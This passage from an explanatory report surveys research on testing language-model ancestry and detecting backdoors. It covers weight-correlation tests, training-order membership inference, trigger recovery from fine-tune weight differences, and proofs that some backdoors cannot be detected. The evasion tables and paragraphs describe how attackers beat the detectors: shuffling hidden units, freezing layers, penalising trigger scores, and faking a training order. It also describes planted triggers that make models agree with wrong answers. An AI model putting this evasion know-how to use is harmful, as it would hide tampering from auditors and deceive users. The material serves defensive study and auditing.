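where h is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its match's position. If five units match positions 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the sum of d² is 4 and r is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With only five units this could easily be luck, but with thousands of units even a weak correlation is significant. Zhu and colleagues convert r to a p-value for each layer and combine the layers.

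The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. Two models trained on the same data from different starting weights therefore count as independent, as do a teacher and a student trained only on the teacher's answers.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the number format. The related models included Llemma, which builds on Llama 2 with another 750 billion tokens of training, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. To check for false positives, the researchers also trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different starting weights. The lowest of the 16 p-values from this check was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

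Someone trying to hide a model's ancestry can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that works whatever order the units are in. Many language models compute each hidden unit from two weight matrices, and as far as the researchers know, an evader has to shuffle both in the same way to keep the outputs unchanged. The second version matches the two models' hidden units once using each matrix and checks whether the two matchings agree.

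This version also works on models with different architectures. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2 3B. They tried to defeat the test by replacing blocks of a Llama 2 descendant with wider blocks trained from scratch to imitate the originals, but it found the relationship every time. There is no mathematical guarantee that its false-alarm rate is correct, though its results on the 141 independent pairs looked like proper p-values. An evader might still find a disguise that works, since nobody can list every possible one.

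### Traces of the training order

If the software company offers W1 only as an online service, outsiders cannot compare its weights with W0. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model's ancestry from its answers. A model gradually forgets text it was trained on earlier, so it assigns slightly higher probabilities to text from late in the training run. Fine-tuned versions usually inherit this pattern.

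The laboratory would sample its training documents, query the service for the probability its model assigns to each one, and correlate those probabilities with the documents' positions in the training order. The null hypothesis is that the service's model is independent of the laboratory's training run. If the laboratory shuffled its data, an unrelated model should show no correlation, even if its developers trained it on the same documents in another order.

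The correlation can be tiny. For a rank correlation r over n documents, the test uses

t = r · √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)).

With r = 0.01 and 10,000 documents, t is about 1 and the p-value is about 0.16. With a million documents, t is about 10 and the p-value falls to about 10⁻²³. The test is more powerful if the laboratory first subtracts an unrelated model's scores, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

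Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and got p-values of around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Many services do not reveal token probabilities, but an examiner can estimate them from the tokens the services return.

They also tested text without any access to the model that may have produced it. Counting phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training run needed several hundred thousand tokens to work well. A few hundred tokens were enough when they repeated the last part of training (for example, the final 1%) several times with the data in a new order, then checked whether the original model assigned the text an unusually high probability compared with the retrained versions. This second method requires the laboratory's training data and a late checkpoint.

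The small p-values are meaningful only if the record of the training order is honest. A dishonest laboratory could query a rival's model first, sort its own documents by the probabilities it received, and present the result as its training order, which would produce a tiny but meaningless p-value. If the laboratory logs a root over the ordered data before training, it can't invent an order later.

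Someone who wants to hide a derived model could train it much longer, which should weaken the trace, or return false probabilities. The tests of ancestry and identity compare as follows:

| Test | What the examiner needs | Null hypothesis | False alarms | Known or likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the service; reference weights | Both give the same distribution of answers | At a rate the examiner chooses | Answer audit prompts with the correct model |
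| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both sets of weights, with the same architecture | Independent starting weights | Exact p-values | Shuffle the hidden units |
| Zhu and colleagues, robust version | Both sets of weights | Independent starting weights | No guarantee; behaved well on 141 pairs | None among the attacks tried |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, with queries | Token probabilities; the training order | Independent of the training run | Exact p-values if the order is honest and random | Much more training; false probabilities |

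### Inspecting the difference from a trusted parent

Once the clinic knows that W1 descends from W0, an inspector can subtract one from the other and study only the change:

ΔW = W1 − W0.

What the two models share cancels out, leaving what the software company added. A backdoor already in W0 also cancels out, so this inspection is useful only if the clinic has other reasons to trust W0.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the difference to find triggers without running the suspect model. Teaching a model to react to a particular word changes the weights that first process that word. The method exploits this in four steps:

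1. It takes ΔW for the layers near the input.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the change acts on that token.
3. It compares this score with the scores for several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model.
4. It reports the token that stands out most, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

The third step is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Suppose "the" scores 20 and "ledger" scores 6. If "the" averages 19 across clean models, with a standard deviation of 2, its score is only 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. If "ledger" averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is 8 standard deviations above the mean, so "ledger" is the more suspicious token.

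Khilar trained small models to name capital cities and planted triggers such as "Quartz ledger:", after which a model agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Khilar then tried to evade it:

| What the attacker did | Triggers found | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on poisoned data in the ordinary way | 14 of 14 | None |
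| Left the earliest layers unchanged | 12 of 14 | None |
| Did the same, then retrained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 | None on GPT-2 |
| Left more layers unchanged and filled them with the changes from a clean model | 0 of 8 | Destroyed it in 4 of 8 |
| Left more layers unchanged and filled them with random noise | 0 of 8 | None |
| Penalised a high score for the trigger during training | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths | None |

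The last attacker needs only W0 and knowledge of the method. It adds the trigger's score to the training loss, so the model learns the backdoor while keeping the score low. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but not in the combined ranking. Reporting the top candidate from each part would have found the trigger, but would also have produced a longer list and an unknown number of false alarms.

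The 14 successes also cover only six trigger phrases and models with no more than half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, about five times the share that Boisvert and colleagues needed for their retail agents, and a smaller share might leave a fainter trace. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose accuracy fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to slightly better than guessing at 7 billion. Finding the trigger also does not repair the model. When Khilar restored every inspected weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

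Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, studied attackers who edit weights directly instead of poisoning data. Changing about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters was enough to make the model print a chosen word after a trigger. The edit did not change the model's most probable next token on any of eight ordinary prompts. Comparing the edited weights with the originals made the edit obvious, because one row had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row.

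Such a comparison works well when the suspect file should match the original, though a digest would also show that something had changed. It works less well for W1, which should differ from W0. Tanveer's rule for weight differences flagged a version of Llama 3.2 3B trained on poisoned data, whose largest deviation was 14.6, but it also flagged a harmless fine-tuned version, whose largest deviation was 14.1.

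Tanveer's full scanner therefore also runs the model, feeding it rare and special tokens and looking for commands in the output. It labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious, so an organisation that blocked suspicious models would have blocked every clean one. Tanveer refined the rule on some of these models, so the results probably overstate how well it would work on new ones.

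### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no detector can find a backdoor in a practical amount of computing time, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe. Better detectors might still catch the attackers who beat Khilar's method.

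One of their constructions works for any machine-learning model but hides the backdoor only from examiners who cannot inspect the model's weights. The attacker adds a check that looks for a digital signature hidden in the input and changes the model's output if the signature is valid. To trigger the backdoor, an examiner would have to forge a signature. An examiner with access to the weights might notice the check.

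The other construction withstands an examiner who has the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it applies only to simple two-layer networks in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data, but hides a secret pattern in the first-layer weights, which are supposed to be random. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving problems known as continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

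This second proof does not cover language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts nearly all of them. But it does rule out a general-purpose test that could efficiently certify any model as free of backdoors. Khilar cites later work that extends such results to pretrained image models, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Khilar also cites a result that covers a class of deeper networks and holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power. The lack of a proof for language models is therefore only weak evidence that their backdoors can be detected.

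These results assume an attacker who can set the weights or the random numbers used in training, so they don't show that every backdoor is undetectable. Someone who only poisons web pages has to rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this limits the attacker, because if training can learn a trigger check from examples, an examiner with the weights can reconstruct it. The 14 recovered triggers fit this argument, but results from a few small models can't establish it.

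The hardest backdoors for the clinic to find would therefore come from the laboratory, the software company, or an intruder with the same control over training. Evidence about the training process can help where inspection fails. For example, the backdoor construction for two-layer networks requires the attacker to choose the random weights. If the laboratory had to derive these weights from a public random number, and an auditor checked that it had, this attack would be impossible.

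### Using the tests with signed records

Suppose the software company signs a record naming W0 as the parent of W1, but started from a different base model. The clinic can check the claim if both sets of weights are public. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, all 69 related pairs gave extremely small p-values, so a p-value of 0.4 from both versions of the test would be strong evidence that the record is false.

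The test would not catch every false claim about a model's parent. If the company had started from a backdoored descendant of W0 but named W0 as the parent, the weights would still show the expected relationship to W0, and the record would pass. Zhu and colleagues note that their test does not distinguish a parent from a common ancestor.

A producer can also hide a parent model by leaving it out of the record, perhaps to avoid its licence terms. In that case, a small p-value is direct evidence against the producer. Zhu and colleagues used this method to confirm that Miqu 70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2 70B.

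The same approach could help with a recall. If the laboratory discovered a backdoor in W0, it could compare W0 with every model of the same architecture on a hub, including models with no record of their parents. With a million unrelated models, a threshold of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and a threshold of 10⁻⁸ about 0.01. Only the exact version of the test guarantees these rates, and it would miss any descendant whose hidden units someone had shuffled. The laboratory would still have to test each relative it found for the backdoor.

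Even a correct family tree omits most of a model's history. An independence test would link W1 to W0 whether or not someone had added 100 poisoned dialogues during fine-tuning, and it could not show who supplied the dialogues or which settings the company used. Those details can come only from a record made at the time of training.
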